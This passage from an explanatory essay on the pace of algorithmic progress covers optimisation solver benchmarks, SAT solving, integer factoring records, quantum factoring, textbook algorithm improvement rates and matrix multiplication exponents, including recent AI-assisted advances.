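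Gurobi's later figures have the same weakness. Bixby multiplied the speedups between its versions from 2009 to 2017 to get a factor of about 43, then multiplied that by 29,530 to get a total of about 1.3 million since 1991. These are also a vendor's figures for its own products, and outsiders have found them hard to check. Mittelmann (2019) recounts in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* that Gurobi used 99 selected instances in 2018 to advertise that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, another commercial solver. Gurobi apologised within days, but the makers of CPLEX and Xpress asked Mittelmann to remove their results from his public benchmarks, and he removed Gurobi's too.

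### Twenty years of solvers on one machine

The study by Koch and colleagues is the best check on these claims, although one of its four authors worked for the company that sells Xpress. They took solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 and, for each instance, used whichever solver of that generation was fastest. Both generations ran on the same modern desktop processor. The headline results, with hardware measured separately, were:

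| | Linear programs | Mixed integer programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | about 20 | about 20 |
| Algorithms | about 9 | about 50 |
| Both together | about 180 | about 1,000 |

Over these two decades, hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms for linear programs and less for integer programs. A factor of 50 amounts to 22% a year, far below the 80% a year that Bixby calculated for 1991 to 2017. The algorithm factors also include some gains from hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old ones could use only one.

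Speedups vary enormously between instances. For nine that Koch and colleagues picked out, the combined speedup from new software and hardware ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. For the instance with the largest speedup, the old software needed 28,354 nodes and more than 32 hours on a Pentium III, while the new software needed one node and 2.67 seconds on the modern machine.

The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 integer programs, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. In a standard collection of 240 instances, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149, and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. It is tempting to divide a day by 104 seconds and report a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues showed how arbitrary such a number would be. They calculated the "speedup" on the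 whole collection for different time limits, and counted each failure as 1, 10 or 100 times the limit:

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six numbers describe the same solvers on the same instances. 

Even the separate figures, the factor of 50 and the 149 newly solvable instances, may overstate the new solvers' improvement. Developers tune their products on public collections, and Koch and colleagues left out instances that the new solvers couldn't solve within six hours. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues note in *MIPLIB 2010* that users tend to avoid models that solvers can't handle, so developers keep improving on models that are already solvable.

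### From unsolvable to solved to easy

Koch and colleagues describe a typical history for a single instance, in three stages:

1. The instance goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of better algorithms.
2. It gets steadily faster through both algorithms and hardware, until people consider it easy.
3. Any further speedup comes mostly from hardware.

One example is a linear program called zib03, with about 29 million variables. No solver could handle it when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. About a decade later, modern solvers on a much larger machine solved it in 16.5 hours, roughly 200 times faster. Memory was part of the obstacle. Koch and colleagues jokingly call the first year's progress infinite, because the program went from unsolved to solved, and they say this pattern is much more pronounced for integer programs.

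The way solvers work helps to explain the stages. A new cut or presolve rule can make a hopeless search manageable, and later ideas can shrink it further. Once the solver needs only one node, there is no search left to remove. The new solvers finished 25 of the 339 integer programs in a single node, compared with 2 for the old ones. The researchers based the stages on long experience and didn't test them statistically, but an earlier study of solvers from 1996 to 2011 is consistent with them. In that study, instances that were already quick did not get faster, and the difficult ones produced most of the average gain.

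Average progress across many problems can therefore be smooth even when progress on each one is abrupt. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that Bixby's integer programming results fit a doubling every 13 months surprisingly well, and attributed this partly to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. A company that needs to solve one particular model may see no progress for years and then suddenly be able to solve it.

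The same mechanism makes recent hardware less helpful. Extra processor cores mainly let a solver explore more nodes at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to explore. More running time doesn't help much either. Only 14 instances took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have let them solve few more within two hours.

New ideas also seem to help fewer instances each time. Koch and colleagues still saw significant improvements with every release, but that isn't true of every solver. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that the new version of SCIP, an academic solver, solved 637 of 785 integer programs, 19 more than the previous version, in almost the same average time. Bug fixes offset some of the gain.

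### The stall in linear programming and the move to graphics processors

In 2012, Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms for linear programs had hardly improved since 2004, and he repeated the point in 2017. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured doesn't quite contradict this, because their period began around 2001 and their new solvers could use more cores. Koch and colleagues also found little theoretical progress and noted that individual algorithms had often not become faster. In any case, the pace had dropped sharply, from 66% a year (a factor of 3,300 over 16 years) to about 12% a year (a factor of 9 over 20 years).

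Difficult linear programs could still hold up integer programming, although many users by then considered linear programming a solved problem. Bixby estimated that about 2% of real-world integer programs were stuck because their linear programs were too hard. In one airline-style scheduling model, the first linear program alone took 18 hours, and the search took 92 days to process 1,710 nodes.

First-order methods, a different kind of algorithm, have since restarted progress. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationships Among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming*, explain that simplex and interior-point methods are poorly suited to GPUs because they rely on solving sets of equations in a largely sequential way. First-order methods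 avoid solving these equations. In the workshop example, such a method would keep a plan and a price per day for carpentry and for painting. At each step it would shift the plan towards whatever is most profitable at those prices, then raise the price of any resource that the plan overuses. These steps take only multiplication and simple corrections, which a GPU can split among its many small processors.

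One disadvantage is that the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so ten times the precision can take ten times as many steps. The answer also usually isn't an exact corner, which integer solvers need to restart quickly at the next node.

Mittelmann has tested the new methods on 65 linear programs, without requiring an exact corner. His results, updated in March 2026, give average times and the number of programs solved:

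| Solver | Intel processor | H100 GPU | Newer B200 GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPT (commercial) | 25 s, 65 solved | 21 s, 64 solved | 15 s, 64 solved |
| PDLP (first-order) | 421 s, 50 solved | | |
| cuOpt (NVIDIA) | | 22 s, 62 solved | 18 s, 61 solved |
| cuPDLPx (first-order) | | 41 s, 61 solved | 26 s, 58 solved |
| HPR-LP (first-order) | | 64 s, 59 solved | 39 s, 54 solved |

On the Intel processor, PDLP was about 17 times slower than COPT. Its GPU descendants come close to COPT or beat it, so the algorithm's value depends heavily on the hardware. The lead is still small. Compared with COPT on the Intel processor, the fastest GPU solver was ahead by about a fifth when run on the H100 and by a factor of 1.7 on the B200, but it solved one program fewer. Chen and colleagues, whose group developed HPR-LP, reported that it performed best among GPU solvers, but it was the slowest of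 the four in Mittelmann's tests. They also proved that the basic algorithm of cuPDLPx is a special case of HPR-LP's, so much of the difference in speed between the two probably comes from the programming.

GPUs look more impressive on very large models. Mittelmann tested four GPU solvers on twelve linear programs with between 6 million and 250 million variables. Between them, the solvers solved eleven, and the largest took 41 minutes. But no single solver solved more than eight, and only one program was solved by all four.

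The gains have not yet extended to integer programs. On 233 instances, cuOpt on an H100 found a workable plan for 225, compared with 227 for a composite of commercial solvers. But cuOpt proved that its plan was the best possible for only 57, compared with 180 for the composite.

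## Logic solving and factoring: two hard problems with different histories

Nobody has found a fast algorithm for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), or one for factoring that runs on an ordinary computer. SAT is NP-hard, while most researchers doubt that factoring is. SAT solvers have improved mainly by exploiting patterns in the instances people need to solve. Factoring offers less to exploit, because people choose large numbers for encryption that have no helpful pattern. The big improvements in factoring came from methods that work better on all large numbers.

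### Backtracking and clause learning on four clauses

A SAT instance is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. Here is a small instance about a guest list:

1. Ann stays away, or Bob comes.
2. Bob stays away, or Cal comes.
3. Bob stays away, or Dee comes.
4. Cal stays away, or Dee stays away.

In the early 1990s most solvers used backtracking search, also called DPLL after its inventors' initials. The solver makes a guess, works out what the clauses then require, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it guesses that Ann comes. Clause 1 then requires Bob to come, and clauses 2 and 3 require Cal and Dee to come, which violates clause 4. The solver goes back and leaves Ann out. Next it guesses that Bob comes, which brings in Cal and Dee and violates clause 4 again. It leaves Bob out only after this second contradiction. If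 it then guesses that Cal comes, clause 4 requires Dee to stay away, and all four clauses hold.

The solver reached the same contradiction twice because it kept no record of the cause. If it had first made guesses for 20 guests who have nothing to do with these four, it could have reached that contradiction up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times.

Clause learning prevents this. The solver traces the first contradiction back and finds that Bob's attendance is enough to cause it. It adds a fifth clause, "Bob stays away", and clause 1 then rules out Ann as well. In larger instances a learned clause usually has several conditions, and it excludes every combination of guesses that would fail for the same reason. The solver can also jump back over several irrelevant guesses at once.

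Biere (2023), in a talk on the history of SAT solvers, lists Grasp (1996) and Chaff (2001) among the seminal clause-learning solvers. Chaff added a bookkeeping trick called watched literals. A literal is a single condition, such as "Bob comes". A clause forces a literal to be true only once all its other literals are false, so the solver doesn't need to inspect a clause with 100 literals every time one of them changes. It watches two that are not yet false and inspects the clause again only when either becomes false. This matters because clause learning produces many long clauses.

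Solvers also began to restart often, dropping all their guesses but keeping the learned clauses, so a bad early guess does less damage. According to Fichte and colleagues, SAT researchers call the resulting jump in performance the "CDCL Revolution" (for conflict-driven clause learning), and most solvers still work this way. The revised time leap challenge doesn't measure this jump, because even its old solvers came later.

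### From timing out to a fraction of a second

João Marques-Silva, one of the developers of Grasp, collected solving times from before and after the change, which Grace reproduces. In seconds, with a limit of 3,000, they were:

| Instance | In 1994 | In 1996 | In 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ssa2670-136 | 41 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| aim200-2_0-no-1 | timed out | 0.01 | 0 |
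| pret150_25 | timed out | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| dubois100 | timed out | 12 | 0.01 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | timed out | timed out | 2.9 |
| c6288 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

In 1994, solvers timed out on five of the seven instances. Two years later, solvers needed less than a second for two of those five and 12 seconds for a third. The speedup on bf1355-638 was about 16,000-fold. Grace couldn't establish which hardware produced these times, but two years of processor improvements would explain a factor of perhaps 2.

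Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate fast progress, so they don't show what happened to a typical one. Even among these, the solvers that did so well on the others still could not solve c6288. In a second comparison by Marques-Silva, a solver from 2008 could not solve it either.

### Competition results from 2007 to 2011

Later progress looks much more gradual. Grace compared the best times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions on 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Solving time fell by an average of 35% between consecutive competitions, or 19% a year. The annual rate was 13% from 2007 to 2009 and 36% from 2009 to 2011. The 2011 competition used newer processors with 16 times as much memory, but Grace thought the difference between the two periods was probably too large for hardware to explain.

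Individual instances varied widely. Some became many times faster, about 6% changed by less than 1%, and a few took two to ten times longer than before. Harder instances gained more:

| Best time in the earlier competition | Annual reduction in solving time |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

Some of this pattern is probably luck. If a solver finishes an instance unusually quickly in one competition, the next competition will tend to show less improvement on that instance, and it will tend to show more after an unusually slow run. Grace noted that this kind of noise also makes the overall average too low.

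The competitions also generated new random instances each time, so developers couldn't tune their solvers to them in advance. Solving times fell by 12% a year for the easier random instances of each type and 29% a year for the harder ones, so tuning doesn't seem to account for much of the progress.

At 19% a year, a 16,000-fold speedup would take about 45 years. The contrast with Marques-Silva's table comes partly from the dates, since clause learning was already standard by 2007 and developers were refining it. The averaging also contributes, because Grace left timeouts out of the average rates. The 19% therefore excludes jumps from unsolved to solved, which are the ones that stand out in Marques-Silva's table.

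### What AI systems added in 2025 and 2026

The first changes written by language models were modest. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved the widely used solver Z3 by 11% on a score that averages running times and counts each failure as twice the time limit. *AutoSAT* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) let a model rewrite some of a solver's heuristics (rules of thumb, for example for choosing the next guess). The resulting solver beat MiniSat, a classic solver, on 12 of 19 sets of instances, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

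By August 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver that a language model had helped to optimise, had won the main track of the SAT Competition. It solved 327 of 400 instances, six more than the runner-up (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). It solved ten more satisfiable instances than the runner-up but four fewer unsatisfiable ones, for which a solver has to prove that no solution exists.

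A month later, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further and let AI agents edit whole solvers. The agents started from five 2024 solvers and made 70 rounds of changes, using only the 2024 instances for feedback. The solvers improved quickly in the first five to ten rounds and more slowly afterwards. The best one solved 347 of the 2025 instances, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB on the same machines. This 4% gain is useful, but far smaller than the gain from clause learning.

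The gains were much larger when agents wrote a separate solver for each type of instance. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) divided a large public collection into 189 families, such as formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. For each family, an agent saw 80% of the instances and wrote specialised solvers from scratch, at an average cost of $37 each. On the remaining instances, the best specialised solver was on average 12 times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners, or 5 times as fast including the time to check the answers.

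Speedups in individual families differed greatly from the average. In one family, the specialist was about 323,000 times as fast, even with proof checking included. In another, it was 917 times as fast without checking but 3.6 times slower with it, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check. The largest factors also depend on the scoring. The time limit was 600 seconds and a failure counted as 1,200, so a factor of 323,000 means that the older solvers mostly timed out and the specialist took a few milliseconds.

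Green and colleagues found that the agents recognised the original problem behind a formula and applied a known technique that suited it, rather than inventing new algorithms. For instance, the chessboard solver shows that there are more rooks than rows. Clause learning can take exponentially many steps on some formulas that elementary algebra solves quickly, but few developers would have maintained a special method for one small family of formulas. As with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998, much of the gain came from existing ideas that nobody had thought worth the effort of implementing.

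Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general solver, which they report won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track as a whole with 276 instances solved, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by the research group SAtRes. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* now put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks and exclude them from the regular prizes.

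### Factoring by matching squares

The RSA encryption system relies on factoring being hard. Each user publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Trying every divisor of a 250-digit number could take about 10¹²⁵ attempts.

The quadratic sieve (1981) and the number field sieve (around 1990) both use a better method. To factor n, they look for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). At least half the time, one prime factor of n divides x − y and the other divides x + y, and computing the greatest common divisor quickly extracts them.

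For example, take n = 2,323 and subtract it from some squares slightly larger than itself:

- 49² − 2,323 = 78 = 2 × 3 × 13
- 55² − 2,323 = 702 = 2 × 3³ × 13

Neither result is a square, but their product is 2² × 3⁴ × 13², or 234². So 234² and (49 × 55)² = 2,695² leave the same remainder when divided by 2,323. This means 2,323 divides their difference, which is (2,695 − 234) × (2,695 + 234) = 2,461 × 2,929. The greatest common divisor of 2,461 and 2,323 is 23, which gives 2,323 = 23 × 101.

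Factoring a large n requires millions of results that split entirely into small primes, so that the program can pick a combination whose product is a square. Most results are useless, such as the result for 50, which is 177 = 3 × 59, because a prime as large as 59 is unlikely to turn up again soon. The sieve finds the useful results without testing each one separately. Since 13 divides the result for 49, it also divides the results for 62, 75 and every 13th number after that.

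The quadratic sieve looks for numbers that split into small primes, and the numbers it tests have a little over half as many digits as n, the number being factored. The number field sieve replaces each of these with a pair of much smaller numbers, one of which comes from an extended number system. Both must split into small primes, which small numbers do far more often than large ones. The method has more overhead, however, so it is faster only when n is large.

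### An improvement that grows with the number

Mathematicians write the running times of these methods in L-notation:

L_n[a, c] = exp(c × (ln n)^a × (ln ln n)^(1−a))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the exponent a matters most. If a were 1, the running time would grow exponentially with the number of digits. If a were 0, it would grow only as a fixed power of the number of digits, and the algorithm would count as fast. The quadratic sieve takes about L_n[1/2, 1] steps and the number field sieve about L_n[1/3, 1.923]. These formulas give:

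| Digits in n | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.35 |
| 150 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270 |

The number field sieve is nearly three times slower than the quadratic sieve at 100 digits and 270 times faster at 250. Some improvements in AI training also depend on scale in this way. These factors are rough because the formulas leave out smaller terms that still matter at these sizes. But the formulas put the crossover at about 124 digits, close to where the record-setters changed methods. A team factored a 129-digit number with the quadratic sieve in 1994, and another factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve in 1996.

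### Why the record curve looks smooth

Most of the records are for challenge numbers from a contest that ran from 1991 to 2007. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) points out that the names are confusing because some give the number of digits and others the number of bits. RSA-768 has 768 bits but only 232 digits, so it is smaller than RSA-260, which has 260 digits. A MIPS-year is the work a machine does in a year at a million instructions per second.

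| Number | Digits | Date | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-129 | 129 | April 1994 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-130 | 130 | April 1996 | about 1,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 3 September 2026 | on graphics processors |
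| RSA-896 | 270 | 19 September 2026 | on graphics processors |

Grace found that the factoring record had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by around 2010, or 5.5 digits a year, with no obvious break when the method changed. The record didn't jump mainly because the new method was only slightly better at around 130 digits, where it overtook the old one. Its larger advantage showed up gradually as people attempted larger numbers. RSA-130 took about a fifth as much computing as RSA-129, but it raised the record by only one digit.

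Counting digits also understates large gains. Factoring a 250-digit number with the number field sieve takes about 170 times as much work as factoring a 200-digit one, so a tenfold speedup adds only about 22 digits. Grace estimated that the computing time used for record factorizations had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990, even after allowing for faster processors. That growth can obscure how much algorithms improved in a given year, which is why Grace could not say how much of the increase in digits was due to hardware.

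The factoring record stopped rising smoothly soon after Grace's survey. It rose by eight digits between 2009 and 2019, then by ten in two months. The same team set the 2019 record and the next one, using the free program CADO-NFS on several computer clusters, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). After another six and a half years, the record rose by 20 digits in 16 days. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, and Stephen Weis then factored RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude, as Weis (2026) recounts in *RSA-896*. The RSA-896 computation ran on idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

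That burst doesn't imply a sudden advance in methods. By the formula, factoring RSA-896 takes only about 6.6 times as much work as factoring RSA-250. Spread over six and a half years, that is an increase of about 34% a year, which better hardware could easily supply. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unsigned website that monitors the records, also attributes them to engineering, not new mathematics. No prize has been offered since 2007, so the dates of the records probably depend largely on when somebody with enough machines takes an interest.

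These records are for numbers with no special form. A variant of the number field sieve exploits the form of numbers such as 2¹⁰⁶¹ − 1, a 320-digit number that volunteers factored in 2012, according to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. As in SAT solving, a recognisable pattern can make an instance far easier than others of its size.

AI agents have since contributed to the methods too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found less computationally demanding ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. By the older formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so even a modest reduction in work brings it noticeably closer to being feasible. The 2048-bit keys now in common use remain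 secure. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, and the formula gives the same figure.

### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 Peter Shor published a factoring algorithm for quantum computers, which can process many possible values together in a single quantum state. It too ends with two matching squares, but it finds them from the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 21, the algorithm can divide the powers of 2 by 21 and keep only the remainders. These are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so their period is 6. Therefore 2⁶, which is 8², leaves the same remainder as 1². The brackets are 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 + 1 = 9, and their greatest common divisors with 21 are 7 and 3.

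For a large number, the period is extremely long, and there is no known fast way to find it on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. Going from 1024 to 2048 bits would therefore multiply the steps by about 8, compared with about a billion for the number field sieve.

Quantum computers are still far from factoring numbers as large as those used in RSA. *Is RSA broken?* reports that 21 was the largest number anyone had factored with Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer as of December 2026. The obstacle is that qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, are so error-prone that a long computation needs many of them just for error correction. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number would take 20 million noisy qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million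 in 2025, so better algorithms have cut the requirement at least twentyfold before any machine could run them at that scale. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA by 2030 and disallow it by 2035.

If a large enough quantum computer is built, the factoring record will probably stop rising smoothly. A machine that could factor 2048-bit numbers would not need to be vastly bigger than one that could factor 1024-bit numbers, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs grow so slowly with the length of the number. The record could jump from 270 digits to 617 within a short time, a gain that would take about 63 years at the old rate of 5.5 digits a year. Researchers could partly anticipate such a jump from estimates of the qubits required and from the size and error rates of the machines, but hardly at all from the record curve.

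## Textbook algorithms: half stand still, a few leap

Linear programming, SAT and factoring became famous partly because people badly wanted faster methods for them, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary problem class develops. Sherry and Thompson looked for a fairer sample in textbooks. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and chose 11 subjects, from cryptography to bioinformatics. For each subject, they picked one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subjects had no early textbooks, so the total was 57. They then traced the problem classes these books treat as important through more than 1,137 research papers.

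The result is a history of 113 problem classes, with an average of eight algorithms in each. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* reports that the team put the data online as Algorithm-Wiki. The study includes only exact algorithms, which always find the right answer to a precisely stated question, and it excludes quantum algorithms. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case asymptotic complexity. Saving memory or spreading the same work over more processors doesn't count.

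This is much better than a list of success stories, but it probably still overrepresents successes, because textbook authors like problems that have a good algorithm to teach.

### One problem class worked through

The maximum subarray problem asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution that tries every start and end and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, Grenander had reduced this to n² steps and Michael Shamos had reduced it to n log n.

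In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list once. For each number, it calculates the largest sum of any run that ends there, which is the number plus the previous sum if that sum was positive. In the example these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9, 1 and 3, and the answer is the largest, 9.

Counting steps on paper and ignoring constant factors, as Sherry and Thompson do, gives these speedup factors compared with brute force:

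| Steps | Published | Speedup factor, n = 1,000 | Speedup factor, n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n³ | 1977 | 1 | 1 |
| n² | by 1979 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| n log n | by 1979 | about 100,000 | about 50 billion |
| n | 1982 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

To compare problem classes of different ages, they convert the total into a yearly rate, where t is the number of years:

yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

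Kadane's speedup, a million-fold for a thousand numbers and a trillion-fold for a million numbers, all came in the first five years of the period from 1977 to 2019. For a thousand numbers, the rate over those five years was nearly 1,500% a year. It has been zero since then and will stay zero, because any algorithm has to read all n numbers. Averaged over the full 42 years, the speedup comes to 39% a year for a thousand numbers and 93% a year for a million.

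### The spread of improvement rates

Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates for 110 of the 113 problem classes:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly improvement of the median class | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| Share of classes that improved faster than hardware | 18% | 30% | 43% |

According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a draft of the same study, hardware became about 50,000 times faster from 1978 onwards. If that period ends in 2017, as the hardware data do, the gain is about 32% a year. The median class improved faster than hardware only for inputs of about a trillion items.

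The three medians are close to the 7%, 15% and 23% a year that would result if the exponent of n in a class's running time fell by 0.01 every year, or 0.5 in fifty years. The median class has therefore improved, but far less than maximum subarray, whose exponent fell by 2.

Few classes are near the median, though. Just under half showed little or no improvement even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median class must be close to the edge of the group that barely improved, so a slightly different sample could in principle move the median a lot. The draft suggests that the median is stable, since it divided the material into 128 classes and got the same three medians. In the draft, 13% of classes improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% improved faster than hardware.

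A rate of 1,000% a year means becoming 11 times faster every year. Going from n³ to n steps can't sustain that rate for long, since even a trillion-fold speedup would take under 12 years at that pace. The classes in this group no longer need exponential time, or made a gain of similar size.

One of them is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges items so that the ones people look up most often are the quickest to find. There are about 6.6 billion ways to arrange 20 items, and about 10⁵⁹⁷ ways to arrange 1,000. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose steps grow only as a fixed power of n, the number of items. In the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced that growth to n log n, or about 10,000 steps for 1,000 items. Nobody has lowered the growth rate since, so a yearly average is a poor description of progress that took the problem from hopeless to easy within a year.

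Improvements are rare. The 113 classes had 163 improvements after their initial algorithms, an average of 1.44 each. Between 1940 and 2019, a class at n³ had a 1.55% chance a year of moving to n², and a class at n² had a 0.5% chance a year of moving to n. At those rates, the average waits would be about 65 and 200 years, respectively. By contrast, commercial optimisation solvers got faster with most releases, and Grace found mostly incremental progress in her six domains.

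Discoveries have also become less frequent. In the 1970s, researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new classes and improved 34% of the classes already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum, that the easy ideas had already been found, or that researchers had moved to approximate algorithms. Part of the fall in new classes may reflect the time new problems take to reach textbooks.

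### What a worst-case count misses

"Little or no improvement" partly reflects how Sherry and Thompson count. They record any change from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another as no improvement, because at a thousand items neither would ever finish. This is reasonable for the sizes they chose, but it leaves out large gains on smaller problems. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, trying every order takes about n! steps (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), while a method from 1962 takes about n²2ⁿ. For 20 cities, that is a speedup of nearly 6 billion times.

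Merge sort, from 1945, never takes more than about n log n steps to sort n items. Quicksort came some fifteen years later and can take n² steps on an unlucky input, so it can't count as an improvement. Programmers adopted it anyway because it is usually very fast. An average class has eight algorithms, and only about 2.4 of them are the initial algorithm or an improvement on it. Some of the others must have been useful for reasons that the study doesn't measure.

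Ignoring constant factors mattered less. Where Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the constants, including them hardly changed the results, and in the classes that went from exponential time to a fixed power of n, the constants even shrank by an average of 28%. They warned that matrix multiplication was an exception.

### Why a problem class stands still

Sherry and Thompson suggest that some stagnant classes are already optimal, some remain intractable and some have received little attention, but they didn't sort the classes by cause. The starting points give a rough idea of the proportions. The first algorithm for a class took exponential time or worse in 31% of cases and n log n steps or fewer in 19%. If most of the 14% that leapt came from the exponential group, about 17% of all classes still take exponential time or worse. Adding the 19% that started close to the minimum gives 36%,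 most of the stagnant half. This is only a guess, since a few classes that began at n steps did improve, such as searching for the nearest neighbour of a point, which went from n steps to log n.

We can be sure a class is finished only when someone has proved a lower bound, a number of steps that no algorithm can beat. The classic example is sorting by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Five items have 120 possible orders, and six comparisons can distinguish only 64, so some lists need at least seven. For a thousand items, the lower bound is 8,530 comparisons, and merge sort never uses more than 8,977, so eighty years of further research could have cut that worst case by at most about 5%.

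A lower bound applies only to the kind of algorithm it was proved for. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can sort them in about n steps without comparing items, by counting how often each number occurs and writing the list out in order. Sherry and Thompson therefore treat sorting with and without comparisons as separate classes.

For NP-hard classes there is usually no such proof, only a long history of failed attempts to avoid exponential time. Beliefs based on that history can be wrong. Many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving SAT with n variables and at most three conditions per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more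 slowly than n, so for any c above zero, it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. The algorithm is still not fast in the sense of taking at most a fixed power of n steps.

It doesn't help anyone solve a SAT instance either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm starts to do something cleverer than trying every combination only at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, treated the refutation as weak evidence about whether NP-hard classes have fast algorithms. It lowered Aaronson's confidence that they don't from 97% to 95%, and a proof of a related conjecture in November raised it to 96%.

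Lack of attention is the hardest cause to establish. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so a neglected class can look the same as one that many people have tried and given up on.

### Matrix multiplication: better exponents, unusable constants

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two N × N matrices in the usual way takes N³ multiplications, because each of the N² entries in the result is a sum of N products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. The method also works for large matrices, because a program can cut each one into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiply the blocks the same way. With N = 1,024 it can do this ten times, saving an eighth of the multiplications each time, which leaves about 26% of them.

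Strassen's method therefore needs about N^2.81 steps, and researchers spent the next half-century lowering the exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the history. Ignoring constants, the exponents imply:

| Date | Exponent | Steps for N = 1,000 | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual method | 3 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | about 260 million | 3.8 |
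| 2024 | 2.371 | about 13 million | 77 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | about 5.6 million | 178 |

Programmers sometimes use Strassen's method for large matrices. But Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 algorithm by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, or of its successors, so nobody has ever achieved the speedup of 77 in the table. They quote the specialist François Le Gall, who blames "huge constants".

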